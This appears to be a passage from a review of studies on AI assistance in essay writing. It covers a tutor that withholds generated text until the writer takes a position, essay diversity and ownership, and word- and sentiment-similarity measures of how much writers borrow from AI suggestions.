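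Faster judging did not come with better error detection. The paper emphasises that people who had to state a position identified the type of flaw correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for ordinary chatbot users (p = 0.003), but this counts only the flaws that people found. Across all flaws the difference was not significant, and the matched-time group did just as well. The position group also had the highest accuracy per minute, but because accuracy was so similar, this mostly reflects the difference in speed.

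Only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked text generation by stating a position used it. For the rest, the experiment mainly tested a strict tutor, similar to the assistants that ask questions. A comparison group that had only the tutor throughout would have shown whether releasing generated text later helps.

### The finished essays

Nobody rated the quality of the essays. Their average length did not differ significantly (277 to 308 words), but people who had to state a position made fewer counterclaims than people with the ordinary chatbot (p = 0.031). This may be because the tutor's instructions barred it from raising counterarguments that the writer had not mentioned. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, late access to an ordinary chatbot made essays less one-sided, a benefit that such a strict tutor may prevent.

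The essays were about equally varied in all four groups, so even the ordinary chatbot did not make people's essays more alike. On a measure much like Maier and colleagues', diversity was 0.179 without AI and 0.187 or 0.188 in the other three groups, compared with 0.065 for 100 essays that Gemini wrote alone. Users of the ordinary chatbot differed greatly in how much they copied, and Nguyen and colleagues' formula shows how a mixture of human and AI text can stay varied.

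Su and colleagues also found no significant differences in ownership, control or satisfaction. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people who had ideas before using GPT-4 felt more ownership, but the questions about ownership were different. Su and colleagues asked whether people would be comfortable publishing the essay under their own name, and someone might be comfortable publishing an essay that an AI mostly wrote.

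### Text similarity as a measure of overreliance

Counting copied text misses paraphrases and borrowed ideas. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used a broader set of measures. They had 47 people read an O. Henry story about two old friends, one now a policeman and the other a wanted man. Everyone assessed the wanted man's decision to keep an appointment made twenty years earlier, and rewrote the ending from the policeman's point of view. Each person saw an AI suggestion for one task, either a full answer to the first or an outline for the second.

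The researchers compared each response with the AI's text in four ways: shared words, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment. Two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway, so the researchers also compared unaided responses with the suggestion those writers had never seen. The score for shared words is:

similarity = different words found in both texts / different words found in either text

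Suppose the AI's text is "Bob was loyal but naive". If a writer then writes "Bob was naive to wait", the two sentences contain seven different words and share three of them, so the score is 0.43. Another writer who takes the same idea from the AI but writes "His devotion blinded him" scores 0, because the sentences share no words.

Seeing a suggestion raised the average score for words shared with it from 0.093 to 0.108 (p = 0.050) and the match in sentiment from 0.040 to 0.092 (p = 0.004). Similarity in meaning did not rise significantly (p = 0.086). Most of the increase came from the task in which the AI gave a full answer. In the task where it gave an outline, only sentiment changed significantly, yet 22 of the 37 people who said they had used the AI's suggestion were referring to the outline. A finished scene can follow an outline closely and share few words with it, so the measures may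 have missed much of what these people borrowed. Because the full answer and the outline belonged to different tasks, the study also can't show that outlines leave writers freer than full answers do.

Welzel and Vincent say they measured "adoption", not overreliance, despite their paper's title. They had checked that the suggestions were accurate, so using them may have been sensible.

They then built a reflective writing interface, an editor with bars that show how similar a writer's text is to the AI's. Writers paste in any AI output they consult, and the bars update as they type. Unlike Su and colleagues' tool, the editor doesn't withhold AI text and lets writers decide how much similarity they want.

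Only four students tried it. One tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down", while another looked at them and concluded, "I could rely more on it". The bars can make people notice how much they have borrowed, but they don't show whether the borrowed material is any good. A writer can also lower the score for shared words by swapping in synonyms without reconsidering the argument, just as someone using Su and colleagues' tool could type a hasty claim to unlock the text. A better test of both tools would include a plausible but flawed suggestion and count how many writers kept the flaw.
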